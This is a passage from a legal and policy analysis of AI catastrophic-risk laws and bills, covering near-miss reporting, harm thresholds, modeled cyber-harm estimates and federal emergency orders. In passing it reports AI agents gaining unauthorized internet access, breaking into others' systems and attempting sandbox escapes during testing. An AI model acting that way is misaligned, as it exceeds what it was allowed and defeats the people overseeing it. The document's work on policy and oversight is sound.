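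A more ambitious change would be to make developers report near misses. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison in which Gomez and others (2026) found no such duty in SB 53, and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold. This case is a strong argument for such a duty. If OpenAI had been required to report the unauthorized internet access it saw in late May, the state would have had a warning roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The duty might also have made the company's leaders take the signs more seriously.

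One good argument against reporting every near miss, though, is the number of reports it would produce. If the British institute's rate of about two unsanctioned actions per test run were typical, a developer that did 1,000 similar runs would file about 1,900 reports. Most would describe an agent that tried something forbidden and failed. Officials would need technical staff to find the few that mattered, and the paperwork would take time that companies could have spent on repairs.

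A reporting duty could also discourage the tests that reveal problems. A developer that looks hard for misbehavior would have more to report than one that hardly looks, and might therefore seem more dangerous. Similarly, METR acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

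Aviation in the United States offers a partial answer, because NASA collects confidential reports of near misses and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, protecting trade secrets and details of unrepaired flaws, but it does not provide leniency for a company that reports its own mistakes.

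California could also adopt a narrower rule requiring a report whenever a frontier model enters someone else's computer system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in and most of the other incidents of 2026, but not the thousands of failed attempts that never get past a sandbox. It would also miss early signs such as the message board in May. Large developers already have to send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state could ask them to include a count of attempted escapes.

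## Why 50 casualties or $1 billion, and how can the risk be judged in advance?

The figures in the three state laws changed more than once before they were final, and California's committee analyses give no reason for the final ones. The laws also specify how bad the harm must be but not how likely, although people usually mean both when they talk about risk.

### How the numbers changed

| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Which harms count together |
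|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Any series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure |
| New York's original RAISE Act, 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No rule |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Those from one incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as signed, later copied by New York and Illinois | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Those from one incident |

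The casualty figure fell from 100 to 50 between July 16 and September 11, 2025, the dates of two hearings on SB 53. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the recent amendments, including one that removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, but left out this change. The list described how the bill had become narrower, so a change that made it broader would have looked out of place. Legislators may have lowered the figure to make up for the bill's shorter list of causes, but that is a guess. Neither hearing's analysis explains why the damage figure in SB 53 is double the one in SB 1047.

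### How older disaster laws set theirs

Older laws also use round numbers, but their purpose is easier to see. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the federal government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. The Treasury cannot certify an attack unless it causes more than $5 million in insured losses, and the government pays nothing until losses from all certified attacks in a calendar year pass $200 million. Congress raised the second figure several times, from $50 million in 2006, to make private insurers carry more of the cost. One can debate the $200 million figure by asking how much insurers can afford.

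Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence." The plant's operator then loses some of its usual legal defenses, and victims no longer have to prove negligence. The commission's rules require a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage beyond the site. Five deaths or hospitalizations within 30 days, or $5 million in total losses, are enough to meet the damage test.

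These figures are far below California's, and officials apply them mainly after an event, when they can count claims and hospital patients. Under SB 53, developers mostly apply the figures to a disaster that has not occurred. A precise number is less useful there because nobody can predict whether an attack would kill 45 people or 55. SB 53's figures are better read as orders of magnitude, so the drop from 100 to 50 probably changed little in practice.

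### Are 50 lives worth $1 billion?

US agencies compare deaths with money by using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 is $13.7 million. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, which adds up to $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The department updates the figure regularly, but a rise of a few percent would not affect the comparison much.

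At that value, 51 deaths are equivalent to about $700 million, and it takes 73 to match $1 billion, so SB 53's casualty and monetary thresholds are roughly comparable. Under the July draft, 101 deaths would have equaled about $1.4 billion. The amendment therefore moved the casualty threshold from somewhat above the monetary one to somewhat below it. Nothing in the committee's analyses suggests that anyone did this calculation.

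Injuries fit the $1 billion figure much less well than deaths do. The Department of Transportation values an injury that it classes as "serious" at 10.5 percent of a life, or about $1.4 million. Fifty-one such injuries come to $73 million, yet SB 53 treats them the same as 51 deaths. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of equipment would cost about $1.45 billion on this scale but meet neither the casualty threshold nor the damage threshold.

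A law about catastrophes can reasonably give extra weight to injured people, since property is easier to replace. But the definition doesn't consistently measure total harm, so a developer that ranks its risks by total harm will sometimes get a different order from the one the statute implies.

### Severity without probability

Suppose two AI models could each help someone release a pathogen. Each year, Model A has a one-in-ten chance of contributing to an attack that kills 60 people, and Model B has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to one that kills six million. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives six expected deaths a year for both.

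Both risks are severe enough for SB 53, and both are probably foreseeable, because experts have warned about engineered pathogens for years. It is less clear whether both are "material". If a material risk must meet a minimum likelihood, Model A's risk is material and Model B's probably is not. But in American securities law, the materiality of a possible event depends on its probability and magnitude together, as the Supreme Court held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Under that test, Model B's risk is as material as Model A's.

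The second reading suits SB 53 better, because it would be odd for a law about catastrophes to make developers write about an attack that might kill 60 people but let them ignore one that might kill six million. But under this reading, almost any risk becomes material if someone imagines a large enough disaster. The word "foreseeable" then has to exclude the fanciful cases, and the statute does not specify how.

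A legislature can write a probability into a safety rule. For decades, Dutch guidance on hazardous installations was that an accident killing ten or more people should happen less than once in 100,000 years, and one killing 100 or more less than once in ten million years. An accident with ten times as many deaths therefore had to be a hundred times less likely. By that logic, Model B is much worse than Model A, although their expected harm is equal. People who think society could recover from 60 deaths far more easily than from six million will find this sensible.

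The Dutch could use such a scale because engineers have long records of how often tanks and valves fail. No such records exist for AI-assisted pandemics. A developer that puts Model B's risk at one in a million cannot easily show that it isn't one in 10,000. At that higher risk, the expected harm would be 600 deaths a year. A required probability might therefore produce false precision. Still, SB 53 could have required developers to state what probability they treat as material, so that outsiders could at least compare their answers.

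The question would have mattered more under the July draft, which would have required a developer to publish its reasons for going ahead with a release that "would pose a catastrophic risk". The final law requires only summaries of the assessments and their results.

### When a criminal comes between the model and the harm

SB 53 requires that the risk be material and that the developer's activity "materially contribute" to the harm. The second requirement is about causation and excludes trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a terrorist's list of supplies.

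New York's original RAISE Act set a stricter test for linking harm to a developer. The Future of Privacy Forum identifies three conditions that SB 53 lacks: the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it, and it had to be preventable through reasonable measures. These conditions applied only when an intervening human, such as a terrorist using the model, inflicted the harm, and not when the model did the damage by itself.

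Courts have long used similar rules to decide who pays for an injury. If a hardware store sells a hammer and the buyer attacks someone with it, the store is normally not responsible, because the buyer's crime comes between the sale and the injury. It might be responsible if the crime was foreseeable and the store could easily have prevented it.

"Probable consequence" is hard to apply to a product with a very large number of users. Suppose 200 million people use a model and one in ten million tries each year to use it for a mass killing. Any particular user is very unlikely to do so, but the developer should expect about 20 attempts a year. A court would therefore find some attempts almost certain if it considered the whole release, but would find no probable consequence if it considered one user at a time.

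SB 53 avoids this problem because it does not mention intervening criminals. A court could not sensibly infer that a criminal's act always breaks the chain of causation, because the weapons clause covers "assistance", which normally means that someone else will build or release the weapon. The lower standard also suits a law that makes companies publish how they assess the danger, which is much less harsh than making them pay for every crime to which their models contributed. New York dropped its stricter conditions when it adopted California's definition.

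### Putting numbers on cyber risk

The governor's working group advised legislators to "center their calculus around the marginal risk", meaning the risk that AI models add to what search engines and other older technologies already pose. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not require developers to subtract that existing risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to subtract it using the statute's own figure.

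They wanted a minimum standard that would apply to every company, because the companies' own thresholds are hard to compare. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached the company's High level, which triggered additional safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a hacking test but crossed no formal threshold, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold after February 2026.

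Anterola and colleagues divide cybercrime into ten routes, from password theft by unskilled criminals to attacks by governments on whole countries. For each route they estimate:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The estimate starts from a baseline without AI help, in which cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year. That figure comes from an earlier study, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The next step is to estimate how many more attempts a model would cause and how often those would succeed.

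A model's test score is used to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. The test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. No model completed all the steps before 2026, when GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Without AI, large companies face an estimated 50,000 attempted ransomware attacks a year. Mythos Preview is assumed to add 5,000, of which 60 percent succeed, as in the test. At $4 million per successful attack, that adds $12 billion in damage a year.

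The table gives the result for six of the ten routes if anyone could use the model online.

| Route | Added attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password phishing | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
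| Attacks through a software supplier | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $175 million |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7.2 million |
| National-scale compromise | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2.4 million |

The added harm from all ten routes totals $67.9 billion a year. The total doubles if anyone can download the model, because users can then strip out its safeguards. It falls to about $320 million if only vetted customers have access, and to almost nothing if the model stays inside the company. To bring the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut criminals' access to about 1.5 percent of its level under open online access. To bring it below the $500 million in SB 1047, the developer would have to cut that access to about 0.7 percent.

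### How far to trust the estimates

These limits are less precise than they look, because most of the numbers behind them are the researchers' own assumptions, as they acknowledge. For example, the figures for vetted access assume that only one in a thousand of the least skilled attackers' opportunities would remain, which nobody has measured. All the dollar figures also rise and fall with the $500 billion estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of five in one direction and two in the other.

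Some of the model's assumptions look doubtful. Even without AI, it implies about seven attacks a year averaging at least $3 billion in damage. Publicly known attacks on that scale, such as NotPetya in 2017 and the $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026, are much rarer. The model also assumes that existing criminals gain nothing from AI, which could make its estimate too low. If today's phishers also succeeded 12 percent of the time instead of 10, that alone would add $16 billion.

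The estimated harm also depends less on the test score than one might expect. An AI model that never finished the simulated attack would still add an estimated $49.9 billion of harm a year, mostly through phishing and fraud by unskilled criminals. This estimate leaves out defenders' use of AI against those crimes, but even if defenders cancelled all the harm from the less skilled attackers, about $18 billion would remain. Within the risk model, the conclusion that open access to such an AI adds more than $1 billion of harm a year is therefore fairly robust, but the conclusion about vetted access is much weaker.

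Perhaps because of this, the minimum standard that Anterola and colleagues propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could finish the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. The standard also requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. This condition is meant to stop one lucky success from deciding the matter, but with the method they chose, a single success meets it, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

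False negatives are the bigger problem. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60 percent of the time. Models also do better with more computing power, so a criminal who used more of it than the testers did might succeed at a task the model failed in testing. Even so, the proposal has an advantage over SB 53's wording, because two laboratories could run the same test and check each other's results.

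### Biological risk and loss of control

For biological weapons, the same approach does not produce a limit. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. This shows why a model's help with planning may matter less than its test scores suggest. If would-be attackers already succeed at a stage nine times in ten, perfect help with that stage raises their overall chance of success by only a ninth, while help at the hardest stage could multiply it.

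Multiplication can also make an attack look less likely than it is, because some stages can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker has two independent ways to obtain a material and each has a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent.

The larger problem is that sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check forecasts against them, whereas security companies see cyberattacks every day and can correct their estimates. The researchers can only describe a possible future standard, which might apply when a model probably doubles the chance of a successful attack, provided that the gain comes at the stages where attackers now fail. Experts would have to estimate each stage separately, and no suitable set of estimates exists yet.

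Their scenarios are also larger than the law requires. They modeled pandemics that could be worse than COVID-19, while SB 53's casualty test begins at 51 people, so a standard set for pandemics would not cover a poisoning that killed 200.

The harm from loss of control is even harder to estimate, and they do not try to. They propose watching instead for AI speeding up its own development, which could make loss of control more likely. Their limit is progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview had reached about 2.7 times the trend. Such acceleration may be a useful warning sign, but it does not help a developer decide whether a model that evades control might kill 50 people.

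### What the single-incident rule leaves out

The words "a single incident" exclude almost all the harm in the cyber estimates. The average successful attack does more than $1 billion of damage in only two of the ten routes, disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise, which together account for about $10 million of the $67.9 billion annual total. Almost all the rest comes from crimes far too small to reach $1 billion individually, and Anterola and colleagues warn against reading their total as a prediction of any incident that meets SB 53's test. Much of this harm would also fail the test because the criminals would be supervising the model.

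The same thing can happen with casualties. If a model gave expert-level help to 30 unrelated poisoners who each killed five people, 150 people would die, but no single incident would exceed 50 casualties.

California's July draft would have covered some of these cases, since a gang that used a model to rob thousands of people would be running one scheme. But it would not have covered the 30 poisoners, whose only connection is the model they used. To include them, a law would have to add up harm by model, or by year as the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act does for insured losses.

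An annual test set at the present figure of $1 billion would not separate catastrophes from ordinary crime. That is only 0.2 percent of the estimated annual cost of cybercrime, so almost any popular model that helped criminals write better emails could meet the threshold. A workable annual test would need a much higher figure, and perhaps a requirement that the harm exceed what an older model would have caused.

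The single-incident rule is therefore defensible in a law about disasters, but disasters may not cause most of the harm. A developer that followed the definition closely could spend most of its effort on the rarest attacks and publish nothing about the phishing its model makes easier.

### Do the figures set an acceptable body count?

This objection became prominent in October 2026, after Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these thresholds mirror California's. Truthdig put the criticism bluntly in its headline, *AI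 Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026). According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics said the draft let technology companies "dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life".

The figures in the state laws refer to harm that a developer can foresee, so the duties can apply before anyone dies. Even a hostile petition, Civic Shout's *Tell Congress* (2026), concedes that the draft's threshold is for "predicted harm, not actual deaths". The figures also don't make smaller harms lawful. If a model's help led to 12 deaths, the families could still sue for negligence, and prosecutors could still charge whoever carried out the attack. The nuclear law works similarly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, but people who lived nearby could still sue, and insurers paid settlements.

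The petition compares AI companies with drug makers, who do not get to decide how many patients must be harmed before regulators step in. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, so drug law does not need a numerical threshold for special scrutiny. American AI law generally lets a company release a model without permission, so lawmakers who want extra duties for the worst dangers have to say where those duties start. People who dislike the threshold may really be objecting to the lack of a licensing requirement.

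This reply has limits because ordinary law mostly acts after people are hurt, while the special duties are meant to make developers look for danger beforehand. SB 53 does not require them to look for dangers below the threshold. A developer that expects its model to contribute to an attack with at most 40 casualties and less than $1 billion in damage can leave that risk out of its framework.

The reply is even weaker when the figure limits what the government may do. Stanciuc says that under Anthropic's draft, no agency or official outside the proposed procedure could suspend a model. Officials who expected 40 deaths would then have fewer options, although Tech Times UK cautions that the draft does not prove they would have no other legal route.

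An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead use such thresholds to exempt frontier developers from liability. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the bill, which OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed, would apply when they cause the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Under such a rule, victims' families could sue the developer only if there were fewer than 100 victims.

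## How precise must a definition be before government can stop a model?

The three state laws use the term "catastrophic risk" to determine what a developer must study and publish, so a vague definition mostly leads to vague documents. But the FRONTIER Act bill would let the government use much the same definition to order a model off the market, and anyone who willfully defied the order could go to prison.

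### When developers set their own thresholds

Under the state laws, large frontier developers choose their own danger thresholds, so two companies can read "expert-level assistance" very differently and both comply. This makes their public reports hard to compare, but a state official's different reading of the phrase does not force either company to withhold a model.

The arrangement also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A large developer must keep the promises in its framework, and a vague one, such as "appropriate safeguards for severe risks," is much harder to break than a precise one. If a company says it won't release a model that completes a simulated network attack in more than three of ten attempts, anyone who sees the results can tell whether it kept its word.

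Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. The act lets developers set the danger levels, so auditors will presumably mainly check whether a company followed its framework. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act bill describes this kind of audit in more detail. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

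Suppose a company promised to test every model for help with nerve agents but tested only four of its five models. An auditor should catch that easily. But the company would pass the audit if it tested all five against a threshold that was far too high.

The federal bill therefore adds a second review for the largest developers. A licensed "independent verification organization" would report at least every six months on whether a company's framework and safeguards were adequate. It could recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to say what it had done or planned to do in response. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although Commerce Department rules could make some corrections mandatory. The government would need an emergency order to stop a model outright.

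### Emergency orders, step by step

The July 2026 text, H.R. 9925, gives this power to the Secretary of Commerce. It applies to every frontier developer, including small ones, and covers training a model or using it inside the company as well as releasing it.

1. **Preliminary determination.** The Secretary concludes provisionally that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing.
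2. **Provisional order.** This takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can't issue a second one against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The government must show that "adequate evidence supports the order", but the bill doesn't say how much evidence is adequate.
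4. **Final order.** The Secretary must now make a full written finding, with facts and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal of up to 90 days needs a new finding.
5. **Court review.** The developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which may set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Suing does not pause the order. Either side can then appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

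Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on March 1 and asks for a hearing on March 11. The Secretary must decide by April 10 and has until April 15 to issue a final order, which would last until mid-July. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional challenges. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse instead, the developer might never get ordinary court review of a six-week delay.

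The civil penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million, and each day counts as a separate violation, so ignoring a provisional order for its full 45 days could cost $450 million. Willful violators also face fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

An order can be narrower than a complete ban. For example, the Secretary could cut off certain users, or forbid a release only while a particular safeguard is missing. Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models that the developer trains largely on its outputs.

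One provision gives officials an incentive not to publish methods for judging these risks. If the Secretary has published such methods, a finding must include a technical assessment that applies them. But the emergency section does not require the Secretary to publish any, and not publishing them saves officials work and leaves a court less to check.

### Does "imminent" add anything?

The bill defines imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a danger of future harm, so "present" could mean either that the danger exists now or that the harm is already happening.

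A model on sale today might have a small chance each year of contributing to a pandemic. The pandemic may never happen, but the risk exists now. If that risk is foreseeable and material, it is literally a present catastrophic risk, and the Secretary could act on it. On this reading, "imminent" excludes little except dangers from models that are still a long way off.

The rest of the bill supports a stricter reading. A verification organization must refer a model to the Secretary if its safeguards fall short "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". Those words would be unnecessary if every inadequately controlled catastrophic risk were imminent. Courts also sometimes use a term's ordinary meaning to limit its statutory definition, as the Supreme Court did with "chemical weapon" in *Bond*. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a hazardous waste case, the Court held that an endangerment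 is imminent only if it threatens to occur immediately.

But the strict reading would make the power much less useful against weapons. Tests in March might show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, when its developer plans to let anyone download it in June. Officials might not know of any terrorist who wants to use it. By the time they learn of one, the terrorist may have a copy that nobody can recall.

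Older safety laws offer a way to define an imminent hazard. Under federal pesticide law, a hazard is imminent if continued use of the product would probably cause unreasonable harm before ordinary cancellation proceedings end. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1972), the D.C. Circuit warned against limiting the term to crises and accepted a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two the proceedings might take. The same court would hear appeals under the FRONTIER Act.

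But that test requires a slower procedure to compare against, and the July text provides no other way to stop a model. Congress could instead ask whether serious harm, or an irreversible step towards it, is likely within 90 days, the length of a final order. Publishing a dangerous model next week would then count as an irreversible step, even if an attack were a year away.

Anthropic's October draft bill, which also required an "imminent" risk before the government could block a model, would have raised a similar question.

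The word "imminent" also affects what other officials may do. Under the July text, an emergency order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A narrow reading of "imminent" would therefore reduce both the Secretary's power and the developer's protection. An official who called a danger serious but not imminent could argue that the limits on emergency orders did not apply.

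That protection would matter, because the government already stops models without a statutory definition. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". The Institute for Law & AI says the powers being used may be legally questionable, and objects that the affected company gets no due process. Executive Order 14409 also sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Developers can't design a model to pass a test they aren't allowed to see. Even a badly worded statute would give companies more grounds to challenge a decision than they have now.

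### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Verification organizations would instead judge whether a developer's safeguards keep a model's catastrophic risk below its anticipated benefits.

Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and has a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, or about $1.4 billion at the Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million per life, so the model easily passes a cost-benefit test. If the true chance is one in 50, the expected loss rises to about $27 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart with confidence.

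A bigger problem is that the test compares a model's total benefits with its total expected harm. Suppose a $30 million filter would halve the risk in the first case. It would prevent almost $700 million of expected harm a year, but the model already passes without it. A very useful model could therefore pass with weak safeguards, while a specialized research model with few users might fail at the same level of risk. Developers could also count the value of cures they hope a model will discover.

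A better test would be whether any further safeguard would cost less than the harm it prevents, which is roughly how courts judge negligence. The duty of care that senators discussed in September is closer to this test. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company that had rejected the cheap filter would struggle to prove this.

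The emergency power does not require the Secretary to weigh a model's benefits. If hospitals depended on a model, switching it off could itself cause deaths. The Secretary could write an order that exempted hospitals, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to consider doing so.

### What courts ask of vague laws

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how vague a law can be. Courts ask whether ordinary people can tell what the law forbids, and whether its wording lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that business regulation can be less exact, partly because companies can consult the law in advance and may be able to ask an agency what it means. The Court also tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil penalties than in those with criminal penalties.

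The state laws are probably safe by this standard because they regulate sophisticated companies and punish violations with civil fines. A developer would have a better argument if a state fined it under an interpretation that nobody had announced. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the agency had changed its approach to indecency without giving them fair notice.

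The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties apply to people who disobey an order, not to people whose model turns out to be dangerous, so they are less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than they seem. The order has to name the model, describe the dangerous activity with "reasonable particularity" and list the restrictions. A company that receives one knows what it must stop doing, even if the underlying definition is unclear. Arbitrary enforcement is the better objection, because the definition does little to stop a Secretary from treating two similar companies differently.

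*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests that a finding based on what a real model did in tests would be easier to defend than one based on an imagined attacker using an imagined future version. The Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had been applying those words to an imagined typical version of each crime. The Court did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what a person actually did. The case concerned prison sentences, so it doesn't directly control an emergency order.

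If Congress leaves "imminent" vague and doesn't expressly let an agency define it, its meaning would also be mostly up to judges in Washington. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, though they still give agencies some room on technical facts.

### Fixed words, agency rules or expert judgment

Under the July bill, Congress would define catastrophic risk once. This would give developers stability and make it harder for a new administration to change the definition, but Congress would have to pass another law whenever the definition missed a danger.

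*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned congressional paper from November 2026, would leave more to agencies. It proposes that the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether the safeguards matched the level.

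The paper bases its approach on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Those systems work well partly because they start from something officials can identify. An inspector can measure how much plutonium a building holds, and biologists know a good deal about how Ebola spreads. But an AI model's hazard has to be inferred from tests, and it can change when someone gives the model new tools. The comparison is more useful for deciding how to respond, since a higher level can bring stricter controls without a ban. RAND examined seven American security compliance regimes, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care security, and found that they aim to improve security by making everyone adopt common standards.

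Expert judgment is the most flexible option, because an assessor can respond to a danger that no rule mentions, but it is also the hardest for a company to predict. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two new bills in Congress that combine expert judgment with government standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

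| Proposal | Who defines the danger | When government could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Congress | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A new Commerce regulator sets up evaluations, without binding safety standards | When it judges a model dangerous | New version from Rep. Lori Trahan |
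| SAFE AI Act | Government, through safety standards | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce regulator | Until it approves the release | Introduced in the Senate |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress | On a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above fixed thresholds | Unintroduced; Anthropic promised revisions |
| Hazard-level paper | Several agencies | No separate power to halt a model | Policy paper |

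The burden of proof may matter as much as the wording. Under the July FRONTIER text, the government has to justify its order, so a model tends to stay on the market when the meaning of "imminent" is in doubt. The opposite tends to happen under a licensing law like MONITOR, where nothing can go on sale without approval. A licensing law can therefore work with looser wording, but the uncertainty disadvantages developers.

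Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 that a law also slow the use of new models for building their successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This rule would require a definition of "much stronger", which is easier to test than a prediction of 50 deaths, though a developer could still dispute which tests to use.

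Similarly, the SAFE draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to set and keep "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They also point out that most of the bill's measures would not apply for 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development. The Secretary's emergency power, however, would start almost immediately.

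### Can officials measure what the law names?

All of these plans assume that someone can tell when a model has become too dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed one proposal for federal rules in June and found that its main requirements relied on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The missing pieces included ways to measure loss of control and a body of certified assessors. The institute expected building them to take several years.

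This is a strong objection to making approval depend on a single score. It is weaker against emergency orders, because officials sometimes have to act on dangers they can't measure well. It also applies less to cyberattacks than to loss of control. Congress could start with the tests that work and add others later. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* likewise calls for institutions that can "update standards over time", although a company that dislikes the current standard also has an interest in keeping it open to change.

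Better testing before release would still miss some problems. Daniel Ho of Stanford told lawmakers to combine testing with reports of harm after release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Those reports would help officials judge whether they had set their thresholds correctly.

### Too weak or too strong?

Many safety and consumer groups think a law that relies on disclosure is not worth having by itself. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other organizations told Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and they wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that developers have backslid on safety commitments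 over the past year and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they set for themselves.

Defenders of the lighter approach, such as the American Enterprise Institute, answer that detailed rules would soon be out of date. That argument was more persuasive when the main worry was premature regulation of a harmless product. After the break-ins of 2026, it is hard to argue that officials should wait for evidence of danger before setting any minimum standard. But the standards could still be bad, and a bad mandatory test might crowd out better private work.

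David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that large companies will write rules that only they can afford to follow. They are involved in the drafting, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. The July FRONTIER text addresses part of the objection by reserving its most expensive duties for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, which few startups have done.

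A more serious risk is that developers could capture their assessors. Each developer would choose and hire its own assessor, which might hesitate to fail a client. The bill requires assessors to be independent of the AI industry, and an assessor could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The government examiners in the hazard-level paper would not depend on the company for fees, although they can also grow too close to the people they supervise.

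People who fear government overreach can point out that the Secretary issues the order, may choose the hearing officer and can overrule the department's own AI security official. A political appointee could use a provisional order to punish a company the president disliked. The time limits and the duty to send every order to Congress within three days help guard against this. Quick court review of provisional orders would help more, and would have little downside if judges left the order in force during the review.

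### What happens to state law

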